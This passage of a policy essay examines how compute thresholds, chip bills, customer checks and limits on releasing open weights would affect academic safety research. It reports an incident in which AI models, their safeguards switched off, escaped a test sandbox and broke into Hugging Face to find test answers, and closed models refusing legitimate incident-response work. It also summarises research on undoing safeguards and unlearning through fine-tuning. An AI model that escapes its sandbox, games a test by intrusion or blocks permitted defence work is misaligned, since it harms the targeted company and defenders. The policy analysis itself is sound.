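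The proposal is now partly obsolete. Its duties on AI training and foreign resellers came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists as revoked. The basic identity check comes from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so it does not depend on Biden's order. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

### California's cluster duties

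California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained a much narrower check. It would have applied to operators of computing clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators would have had to check a customer only when the customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, normally more than 10²⁶ operations costing more than $100 million.

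The operator would have recorded the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assessed whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have logged IP addresses and access times, kept records of its compliance for seven years, and been able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

The duties on computing cluster operators in California's SB 1047 would have placed almost no burden on academics, because no university trains models on the scale the bill covered. The bill also called for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would serve researchers. Newsom's veto message criticized the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, but did not criticize the duties on cluster operators.

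### How far a university is from the threshold

An H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Real jobs achieve only part of that. At 40% utilization, eight H100s running for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) perform

8 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ operations.

That is about 12,000 times below 10²⁶. The table makes the same assumptions about speed and utilization.

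| Threshold | Where it appears | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days | Time for eight H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Biden's 2023 order; SB 1047 | 97,500 | 1,000 years |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 9,750 | 100 years |
| 10²³ | Biden's order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 98 | 1 year |

Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization. At the chip speed used here, it would take about 38,000, but either number is far more than a university could obtain.

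Eight chips is a realistic figure for an academic laboratory. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that they commonly had between one and eight chips for days or weeks at a time. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or less out of five. The sample is small, and researchers who are short of computing may have been more likely to respond. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had earlier surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, who were more likely to see talent than computing as the main constraint on their work, but that survey predates the rush to work on large language models.

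Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing and relied on their universities' machines. Identity checks at commercial clouds would not affect them unless the law also treated universities as cloud providers. The 2024 Commerce proposal might have treated a university that way if it let outsiders use its cluster, because the proposal covered free services.

Even a high threshold could catch a university if the cloud company added up everything the university had ever run instead of counting each project separately. A university that rents 1,000 H100s and runs them all year at 40% utilization performs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Its total would reach about 50% of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations after four years and the full threshold after about eight, even if no single project had come close.

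The biological threshold is different because an academic group could reach it. Ninety-eight chips for a month is a lot for a university, but a well-funded laboratory or a national computing centre could provide them. A check at that level would cover some academic biologists, which may be justified if their models could help somebody design a virus.

### A rule against running banned weights

High training thresholds do not help academics if the rule covers running a banned model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher would need 20 of them just to hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. Clouds usually rent these chips in machines of eight, so the researcher would need three machines.

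Running a model takes much less computing than training one. Each token requires roughly two operations per parameter, so K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs at most about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations to write a million tokens. 10²⁶ operations is about 18 million times as many. Ansari points out that existing training thresholds do not cover the use of finished models. Identity checks on that use would have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software, and would raise more serious privacy problems.

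A cloud company that had to keep customers from running K3 could inspect what they load, but Heim and colleagues consider routine inspection unacceptable. It could instead check everyone who rents enough memory to hold the model. But people rent 20 chips for many other reasons, such as training a small model or simulating proteins, so nearly all the customers it checked would not be using K3.

Academic researchers would also be small customers. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to work smoothly partly because its customers would spend tens of millions of dollars and negotiate with a sales team, which leaves time for a check. A graduate student who rents 20 chips for an afternoon pays by card. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, four hours would cost the student $240. A $39 check would cost the company 16% of that, and waiting for approval could easily take longer than the experiment.

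Some chips have a secure area that could eventually let customers prove facts about a job without revealing their data. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that developers had not yet fully tested these methods in commercial use. It would be particularly hard to prove that a model is not a modified copy of a banned one.

### The two bills on chips

Export controls restrict where chips can go, but someone abroad can still rent a chip in the United States over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control these rentals too. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025.

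The bill covers access by a "foreign person" through a network connection, according to the official summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. BillTrack50 adds that the access must pose a serious national security risk. Academics would barely notice if Commerce used the power only against Chinese military laboratories, but if it required licences for many foreign users, cloud companies would have to find out which users were foreign. Anthropic could not identify its foreign users in June 2026, so it shut its models off for everyone.

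To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way to verify their location. One common method is to send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would give exporters 180 days to add location checks and require them to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering.

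The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In July the bill was likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to a report reproduced by Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Neither this bill nor the Remote Access Security Act appears to have become law.

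Location checks would barely affect an American laboratory, but a university in Kenya might have to explain why it had moved a server to a partner campus abroad. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the added hardware or software would give attackers a new way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location checks can protect privacy and would let the US government approve more exports because it could tell where the chips went. If so, universities in countries where the US government worries about smuggling could find it easier to buy chips. The checks reveal a chip's location but not which model it is running, so they would do little to enforce a release limit.

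### Which researchers would bear the burden

Foreign students are the most exposed, but how exposed depends on how the rules define a foreign person. American export law generally treats people as foreign unless they are citizens, permanent residents or protected persons such as refugees. By that definition, an Indian doctoral student in Ohio who logs in to a machine in Virginia is a foreign person. American sanctions orders usually count anyone in the United States as a US person, which would exempt the same student except when they were abroad, such as on a summer trip home. A laboratory with students from several countries might find it simplest to give the cloud account only to the Americans.

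A large research university has an export-control office to handle the paperwork, but at a small college the professor may have to do it. Some of the identity-check questions also fit universities badly. Nobody owns 25% of a public university, so the cloud company would have to decide who controls it and might ask the trustees for their home addresses.

Researchers in countries not allied with the United States could lose access to chips or cloud computing for reasons unrelated to their work. The 2024 proposal would have let Commerce restrict accounts across a whole jurisdiction, which could include its universities. Egan and Heim's high-risk profile includes anyone from a country on an international money-laundering blacklist (North Korea, Iran and Myanmar in August 2023). Heim and colleagues also discuss a "club" in which countries would get advanced chips only if they adopted similar checks,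 so a university could be shut out by its government's refusal, which it could do nothing about.

Other researchers need to keep their work private, for example because they hold medical records, interview dissidents or study government surveillance. A log of who connected from where can expose such a project even if the cloud company never looks at the data, and governments can demand the log. Heim and colleagues cite 2022 orders under American foreign intelligence law for access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They also note that European courts struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. A European hospital might therefore keep its research off American clouds.

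### The comparison with banks

Supporters reply that banks have verified their customers for decades and that people still open accounts. Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of the information the checks would require. Egan and Heim add that most customers use either far less computing than the threshold or far more, so few would be near it. Microsoft, which would have to carry out the checks, has called for them.

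This is a good reply for a scheme like SB 1047's, which would check only customers buying enough computing to train a frontier model. It is weaker for the 2024 Commerce proposal, which would have checked every foreign customer. The cost per person would still be modest, as it is at a bank, but banking checks are expensive in total. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022.

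Banks have responded to rules on checking customers by closing the accounts of those who bring in little money and look risky, such as charities working in war zones. A foreign student with a free account is a similar customer for a cloud company. The comparison with banks fails for a ban on running particular weights. A bank can check a customer once and then watch the size of their payments, but a cloud company would learn almost nothing about which weights a customer is running from the size of a job.

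Efforts to catch evasion could also subject small customers to checks they were meant to be spared. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting theirs into smaller ones. AI developers could likewise divide a training run among several cloud companies to stay below a compute threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest looking at customers below the threshold to catch this. Regulators may also want to lower the threshold, since training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of danger. Either change would make academics more likely to face checks.

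## Safety and security work that needs downloadable weights

Many studies need only a model's answers, which the developer of a closed model can supply through an interface (a website or software connection to the model on the developer's servers). Other studies look inside a model or change it, and a release limit could end that work on any model it covers.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) sorted the ways researchers use language models into eight kinds. Five required the weights, including compressing a model, combining it with another and training it further on large amounts of new text. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals usually required them too, because interfaces offer only limited versions of both. The eighth was prompting, which was almost the only kind found in the 137 sampled papers that used closed models. Developers could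 give outsiders more access, but they worry about exposing their intellectual property.

### Looking inside a model and changing it

A language model processes a prompt through many layers of arithmetic, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. People who use a model through an interface usually see only the final text. For *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues recorded the activations of two small open models, a Qwen and a Llama, while the models flattered the user and while they did not. They subtracted the average activations without flattery from the average with it to get a pattern for flattery. Adding this pattern to a model's activations made it flatter people more, and tracking the pattern during fine-tuning showed when training was changing the model's character. The project came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which can read Claude's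 activations, but the experiments used models that anyone could download.

To find out whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning, a tester has to train the model on harmful material, as an attacker would, and see how long the safeguard lasts. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning through an interface, but they choose the method and can reject the data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering text about biological threats out of the training data. The models largely resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites other attempts, such as GIFT for image generators and Antibody for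 language models. If one of these defences works well enough, developers could safely publish models that a release limit would otherwise cover.

Other researchers work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. When a model stops answering questions about nerve agents, the knowledge may be gone or may still be in the weights, and the model's answers look the same either way. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks* by attacking the weights, and they could undo the best unlearning methods then available within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Someone who could only send prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

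In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) needed only OpenAI's fine-tuning service to discover that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. But outsiders who wanted to know why had to reproduce the effect in open models, because only OpenAI could read GPT-4o's activations.

### Repeating an experiment

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a closed model only until its developer updates or retires it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) checked the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing against the retirement dates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish. Of the 20,575 papers that used those companies' closed models, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the developer had marked for retirement, and 34.3% relied on at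 least one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers, all the closed models used from these companies had been shut down. The number of papers affected by retirements nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

Dong and colleagues also cite a study of 85 software-engineering papers that relied on OpenAI's models. Other researchers could not fully reproduce any of the papers, partly because some models had been retired. Authors also often leave out which version they used, and only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version.

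Nobody can retire weights that a laboratory has saved on its own disks, but many researchers do not save them because they expect the hub to still have the file next year. If a hub deleted a model to comply with a release limit, later researchers would have little more access to it than to a retired closed model, unless they found someone who had kept a copy and was allowed to share it.

### How much research uses open weights

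Since 2023, 53.6% of the papers Dong and colleagues examined have used at least one open-weight language model, and 47.8% have used a closed model from one of the three big developers. Many used both. Of the papers that used open models, about two-thirds used one from Meta and 38% used one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

These figures cover all research on language processing, of which safety is a small part. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 2,328 safety papers at machine-learning conferences. In 2023, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, overtook work on inputs designed to fool a model and became the largest area. The count does not record which models the papers used, but interpretability usually requires access to a model's activations, so safety researchers probably depend on open weights at least as much as the rest of the field. Stephen Casper,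 who worked on both the filtering and tampering studies, said in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that the benefit of open weights to safety research is "really hard to overstate".

### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

Security teams also use open models, and for them a model's refusal can be a more urgent problem than a delayed paper. On July 9, 2026, an AI agent began breaking into Hugging Face. It uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software, which let it run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models, detected the intrusion.

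Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to know which ones had done damage. The team first sent the material to leading closed models through commercial interfaces. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

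The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). By then, Fable had the stricter filter that Anthropic added after the June shutdown, but Hugging Face's first account did not identify the filter that blocked its requests.

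The team switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The model helped them reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and the stolen credentials never left the company.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. The company had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the test, and they escaped the test environment through an unknown software flaw.

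The case is good evidence that filters can block a legitimate defender in an emergency and that an open model can do the work instead. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites it as a reason not to ban foreign open models. The case is weaker evidence that the defender needed a model as strong as GLM-5.2, because Hugging Face did not report trying a smaller one and sorting a log is easier than planning an attack. Hugging Face also earns its money from open models, so it had reason to tell the story. Even so, it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

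Closed models whose owner had weakened their safeguards carried out the breach, so it is not evidence of harm from open weights either. But Uren expects open models to be capable of similar attacks before long. He cites a British government finding that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier.

Delaying a model's release could also matter. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13, 26 days before the attack began. If a rule had held the model back for two months of testing, Hugging Face would have had to use an older one, which might or might not have been good enough.

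### Whether approved access would have been enough

Both OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes that loosened the filters for defenders. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but did not say how many applicants it had refused (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Users in the top tiers got a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work. Anthropic's programme began in mid-April, according to AppSec Santa (2026), whose author was blocked one morning and approved by that afternoon.

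OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach. Anthropic's programme at that time covered its Opus and Sonnet models, so approval would have made Opus more useful but would not have unlocked Fable. Anthropic reorganized it in October into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Approved users | Target for a decision |
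|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organizations | The same for critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

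The Defense tier covers what Hugging Face was trying to do. Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations must provide their registration details and confirm certain security measures. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it warns that approved users may still encounter some blocks.

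This would probably have solved most of the refusal problem for a company that had enrolled in advance. A company that applied during the attack would have been worse off, because the intrusion lasted about four days and a two-day wait would have taken up half of that time.

Approval would have helped less with confidentiality. Anthropic generally requires approved users to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, although organizations that already have an exemption for certain models can keep that exemption. OpenAI warned that its less restricted models might not be available to customers who want nothing stored. Hugging Face would have been sending its stolen credentials to another company during a break-in, without knowing whose model was behind the attack. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would have given the evidence to the company whose models were responsible.

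Approved access can also disappear. After the June order that shut off Fable and Mythos, dozens of security leaders warned that the government might be weakening American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Fable returned eight days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the attack had begun two weeks earlier, Fable would have been unavailable even to users Anthropic had approved.

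OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, proposes a more precise form of approval in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. It argues that the provider refused because it could not check the request. If Hugging Face could have attached proof of who it was, where the logs came from and what they would be used for, the provider could have made an exception for that one job. This would help in an emergency, since the customer would not need standing permission to do dangerous things. The purpose would be the hardest part to prove, because an employee with real access to a company's logs could still use the answers to plan the next attack.

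### What could replace the weights in research

The defender programmes make a model refuse less, but they do not give anyone access to its activations or let outsiders change its weights. A security team reading logs can use them instead of open models, but they do little for someone studying unlearning.

A developer could let researchers read and alter a restricted model's activations without releasing its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project based at Northeastern University, offers this kind of access to large open models. It runs the models on shared machines, where researchers send short programs that read or alter the activations, and it sends back the results. But someone who can edit activations can often suppress a model's refusals, so the provider of a restricted model would have to vet users or inspect their programs. A long enough series of answers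 might also help a rival copy the model.

A secure facility would keep restricted weights on machines without an internet connection. Researchers would visit, run any experiments they liked and take home only results that the staff had checked. American statistical agencies already let approved researchers use confidential census and tax records on similar terms. The July breach led to a similar arrangement for AI, when OpenAI asked the outside organizations METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. The assessors worked on site and took no payment, according to Breached.Company.

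So outsiders can investigate a model too dangerous to publish. But OpenAI decided whom to invite, and a university group with a question awkward for the company would have had no right to take part. A public facility could choose projects by scientific merit, but it would have few places. A facility with 20 desks could take about 100 projects a year if each project needed a desk for ten weeks, whereas language-processing researchers alone publish more than 6,000 papers a year that use open weights. A facility of that size would be enough only if few projects needed restricted models.

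People who test closed models for flaws often have to break the terms of service, for example by trying to get a model to produce something forbidden, and they risk losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to not suing researchers or suspending their accounts over good-faith research that followed rules on disclosing flaws. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in support. The paper also criticized researcher access programmes, because a company that picks its own testers can favour friendly ones.

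The proposal has had only limited success in law. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the federal ban on breaking digital locks, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms. In 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by a group that included Longpre and Kapoor, extended the idea. It called for standard flaw reports, company programmes that protect the people who submit them, and a shared centre to pass each report to every developer it affects.

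These protections would make closed models easier to test but would not give anyone the weights. They also bind only the developer. Under a release limit, a tester might have the developer's promise and still find no hub that would host the modified model needed to check the result.

Dong and colleagues add that the filters restrict legitimate science in some fields. Anthropic and OpenAI use small classifiers to block certain requests about chemical, biological and nuclear subjects, and these classifiers can also block harmless work. Dong and colleagues say that access to unfiltered models remains limited to large corporations.

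### Which questions need the strongest models

People who favour a release limit can reply that most of this work would continue as before. Özcan and colleagues want to restrict only advanced models that fail a safety assessment, and point out that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face are about 400 times the size of others. The limit would not apply to the smaller ones.

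The evidence on what researchers use supports them. The median open-weight model in Dong and colleagues' count had 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. Most of the models Miller and colleagues examined had between 7 and 70 billion. In their sample, 49 papers needed the weights of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. All the studies of flattery, filtering and unlearning described above used models of roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters.

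But researchers also use small models because they cannot afford to run large ones, so their choice of model is weak evidence of what their research questions require. Those questions are easier to assess one at a time.

A small model is enough to develop a way of reading activations, or to show that fine-tuning can remove a safeguard. Researchers can also find out that a defence fails by testing it on an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes an afternoon of computing. But if the defence works, somebody still has to test it on a stronger model before relying on it there. Testing it on a range of permitted sizes would show whether it gets weaker as models grow, although the trend might not continue past the largest one tested.

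Other questions require a capable model, such as how a model behaves after breaking into a company. The July logs provided unexpected evidence on this. According to Forlini, a Hugging Face employee found that every time the agent gave a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face learned this without the weights. Many questions about dangerous behaviour concern what a model does, and researchers can answer those from a log or through an interface.

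The hardest cases for a release limit are questions that need both a very capable model and its weights:

- Can a monitor that reads activations catch a model that is good at deceiving people?
- Can developers remove hacking skills from an excellent programmer without ruining its programming?
- Does filtering biology out of the training data still work when the model is clever enough to deduce what is missing?

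Few published papers are clearly in this group. Of the 2,328 conference papers on safety, 55 evaluated dangerous capabilities and 53 concerned monitoring. Together these make up less than 5%, and some of them needed only prompts. The count leaves out reports that AI companies publish themselves, and a few papers can matter more than the rest. Still, the low count suggests that a few secure facilities and richer interfaces could cover much of the work that a narrow limit would interrupt, if developers had to admit researchers they had not chosen.

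The loss would grow over time if the limit stayed fixed. Uren reports a gap of four to seven months between open models and the frontier. If the limit froze open models at their present level while closed ones kept improving, researchers using open weights would be studying models 28 to 31 months behind the frontier after two years. The gap would widen more slowly under a limit on only biological and hacking abilities, because developers could publish stronger models with those abilities removed. Removing them would be easier for biology than for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

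A high danger line also protects researchers only if hosts apply it accurately, because safety research produces models that look unusually dangerous. A laboratory may train a small model to lie so that it can test a lie detector, or publish a copy of a model with a safeguard removed to test that safeguard. A keyword search of model cards would flag both models, however weak they were.

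## The power that enforcement gives to a few companies

When a hub wrongly removes a laboratory's model, the laboratory can ask the hub to reconsider, or it can upload the model to a site with fewer users. Enforcement through intermediaries would leave many more decisions about removal to a handful of companies. These companies might apply rules that no outsider can review, or favour their own products. A government might also press them to suppress material that it cannot legally suppress itself.

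### How concentrated each chokepoint is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among 100 companies scores 100. The American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated that Amazon had 30% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Squaring those shares gives 1,469 points (900 + 400 + 169) on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The many smaller companies add little, so the total is somewhat below the threshold for a highly concentrated market. But the estimate covers ordinary websites and databases as well as AI, and specialist companies such as CoreWeave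 also rent out AI chips.

The supply of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that share alone adds at least 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. Google and Amazon designed much of the rest, so two of the three largest cloud companies also design chips.

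Hugging Face's share of open-model distribution is harder to establish. Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work there, call it the "primary global platform" for sharing open weights, but their download records come only from Hugging Face. Its rivals include Alibaba's ModelScope and Civitai, an American site for image-generation models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) cites 2023 estimates of 25 to 30 million monthly visits to Civitai and about 18 million to Hugging Face. Visits are a poor measure of distribution, since software can download a model without anyone opening the website, but these estimates suggest that Hugging Face does not dominate every kind of model.

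Meanwhile, downloads from Hugging Face have become less concentrated among a few developers. Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that the share going to developers outside the top 20 has since risen from about 20% to more than half. Most of these developers depend on Hugging Face but have no legal department and little leverage over the company.

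### Hugging Face and GPT-4chan

In the summer of 2022, the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board notorious for far-right hate. A bot running the model, GPT-4chan, posted there more than 30,000 times. Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where a graduate student tried it on harmless tweets and got a racial slur in one reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another.

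Hugging Face had no content policy at the time, but its terms of service let it remove anything "at our sole discretion" if it had a concern. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's discussion page that he did not support the experiment. He was willing to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let people try or deploy it with a click. The staff eventually blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study how to detect toxic speech.

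Blocking GPT-4chan may well have been right, but Kilcher had no rule to consult before uploading it, and the conditions the chief executive set out publicly did not settle the matter.

Hugging Face published a content policy that August. It gave guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited feedback. A new policy in June 2023 covered everything on the site. Under it, staff consider where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Among other things, the policy restricts content that promotes weapons development and content that violates "any applicable law or regulation", apparently in any country. These clauses are broad enough for Hugging Face to remove many of the models that a release limit would cover, even if no law required it to.

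In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face emphasizes consent and promises to intervene "only when necessary". It encourages open discussion of disputes on the site and gives an email address for concerns, but the announcement does not describe an appeal procedure.

A hub can also enforce rules it did not write. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model called XiJinPing_Singing, which presumably let users generate songs in the voice of China's leader. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". Gorwa and Veale point out that the model could have produced political satire that many countries protect. Hugging Face published the removal request with parts blacked out, so it is unclear whether the complaint came from the software's owner, a government or someone else. It also removed a similar project named after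 Winnie the Pooh, a character often used to mock Xi, without publishing any request.

Hugging Face's policy lets it enforce whatever licence an uploader chooses, and some licences contain unusual conditions. The licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, requires users to obey Chinese law. Meta's Llama 2 licence ended if the user brought a copyright claim against Meta over the model. If hubs also had to enforce a release limit, developers would have to follow the law, the hub's policy and the licence of every component they used.

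### GitHub and Civitai

GitHub, a software-sharing site that Microsoft has owned since 2018, has faced similar disputes for longer. In 2021 a Beijing industry association said that speech synthesizers imitating Xi broke Chinese law and asked GitHub to remove them. Many remained available in Europe, which suggests that GitHub refused to remove them worldwide. Two large American hosts therefore treated similar software differently.

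In October 2020 the American recording industry demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos, arguing that it was a tool for breaking copyright protection. GitHub complied, then restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice that it did not break any such protection. The company also set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar demands. Between June 2021 and September 2023 it offered legal help in more than 40 cases, though Gorwa and Veale could not tell how many developers accepted. Developers who contest a removal must identify themselves, which may expose them to a lawsuit.

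The outcome for youtube-dl depended on its fame and on having a host that could afford lawyers. An equally lawful program with 200 users would have drawn much less protest.

A host can use its discretion to do very little, as Civitai did. The site launched in late 2022 with almost no moderation, and its staff said they had copied their terms of service from a standard hosting agreement because "none of us are lawyers". When an artist known as SamDoesArts complained about a model that imitated his style, Civitai emailed him to say that it would leave such models online and hold a contest for the best imitation.

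Civitai adopted detailed rules in 2023, including a ban on sexual images of real people. But it sent a model for human review only if the uploader had labelled it as depicting a real person or a minor, and people making abusive images had a strong incentive to leave the label off. Other users complained that the new rules went too far, and one reported spending an hour downloading celebrity models before the site could delete them.

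Both kinds of failure could also affect release limits. A hub as small as Civitai, which reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, could ignore a dangerous model, just as it ignored an artist, because nobody had made it responsible. And if users expect removals, they will save copies, which makes the removals less effective.

### When the host sells a competing product

A cloud company may profit from removing an open model. Google sells its own closed Gemini models, Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic.

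Suppose a cloud company makes a monthly profit of $10 from each customer running an open model and $40 from each customer using a closed one. If it removes the open model and 30% of those customers switch to the closed one while the rest leave, its monthly profit per original customer rises from $10 to $12. The host's gain from keeping the model, b in the earlier arithmetic of liability, is then negative. The company would want to remove the model even if it were certainly lawful, and could use a safety rule as an excuse.

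Competition normally limits a cloud company's power to remove an open model that competes with its own closed model, because customers can take the open model to another cloud. The removal loses the company money if fewer than a quarter of the open model's customers switch to its closed model. But if one company's complaint could get a model removed from every cloud, customers would have no cloud to run it on.

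The three largest cloud companies have so far lobbied for open weights, and all three signed the July 2026 letter supporting them. Their incentives could change if closed models became a larger part of their business.

The closest GitHub has come to an apparent conflict of interest was in 2021, when it removed code showing how to exploit flaws in Exchange, an email server made by its owner, Microsoft. Security researchers routinely publish such code once the maker has issued a fix, and some saw the removal as Microsoft protecting its product. But hackers were already using the flaws in attacks, and GitHub continued to host Metasploit, a toolkit that includes an exploit for Microsoft's Windows. After consulting users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks. The removal is therefore weak evidence of favouritism, but it shows that ownership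 can make even a defensible decision look suspect.

### What the closed labs want

Companies that sell closed models could benefit from release limits without owning a hub or a cloud. In July 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House from outside, wrote that the leading closed labs were already a duopoly by revenue and "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies had brought officials an idea for banning open models.

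According to The Decoder, OpenAI told the New York Times that both open and closed models have a role, and that progress in Chinese open models was a reason for a national framework. Amodei, replying for Anthropic, addressed the charge of self-interest. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using such models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

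These accounts are partly compatible, because a lab can oppose a ban on all open weights and still press for restrictions on Chinese developers, as the Times reported both companies had. The source's claim of repeated proposals for a ban is more damaging, but the source is anonymous and did not say which labs or allies were involved.

Many of the people making accusations also have commercial interests. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money. Venture capitalists like Sacks profit if startups don't have to pay a closed lab.

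The effects of a rule are easier to judge than the motives of its supporters. Suppose every capable model has to pass a $2 million safety test. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but it could stop a university consortium from releasing a free model. Brookings warns that rules penalizing open weights would favor closed systems. A public body could pay for the test, so that developers with little money could still meet the safety requirement. If a lab opposed public funding for the test, Sacks's accusation would be more convincing.

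### When a government presses the host

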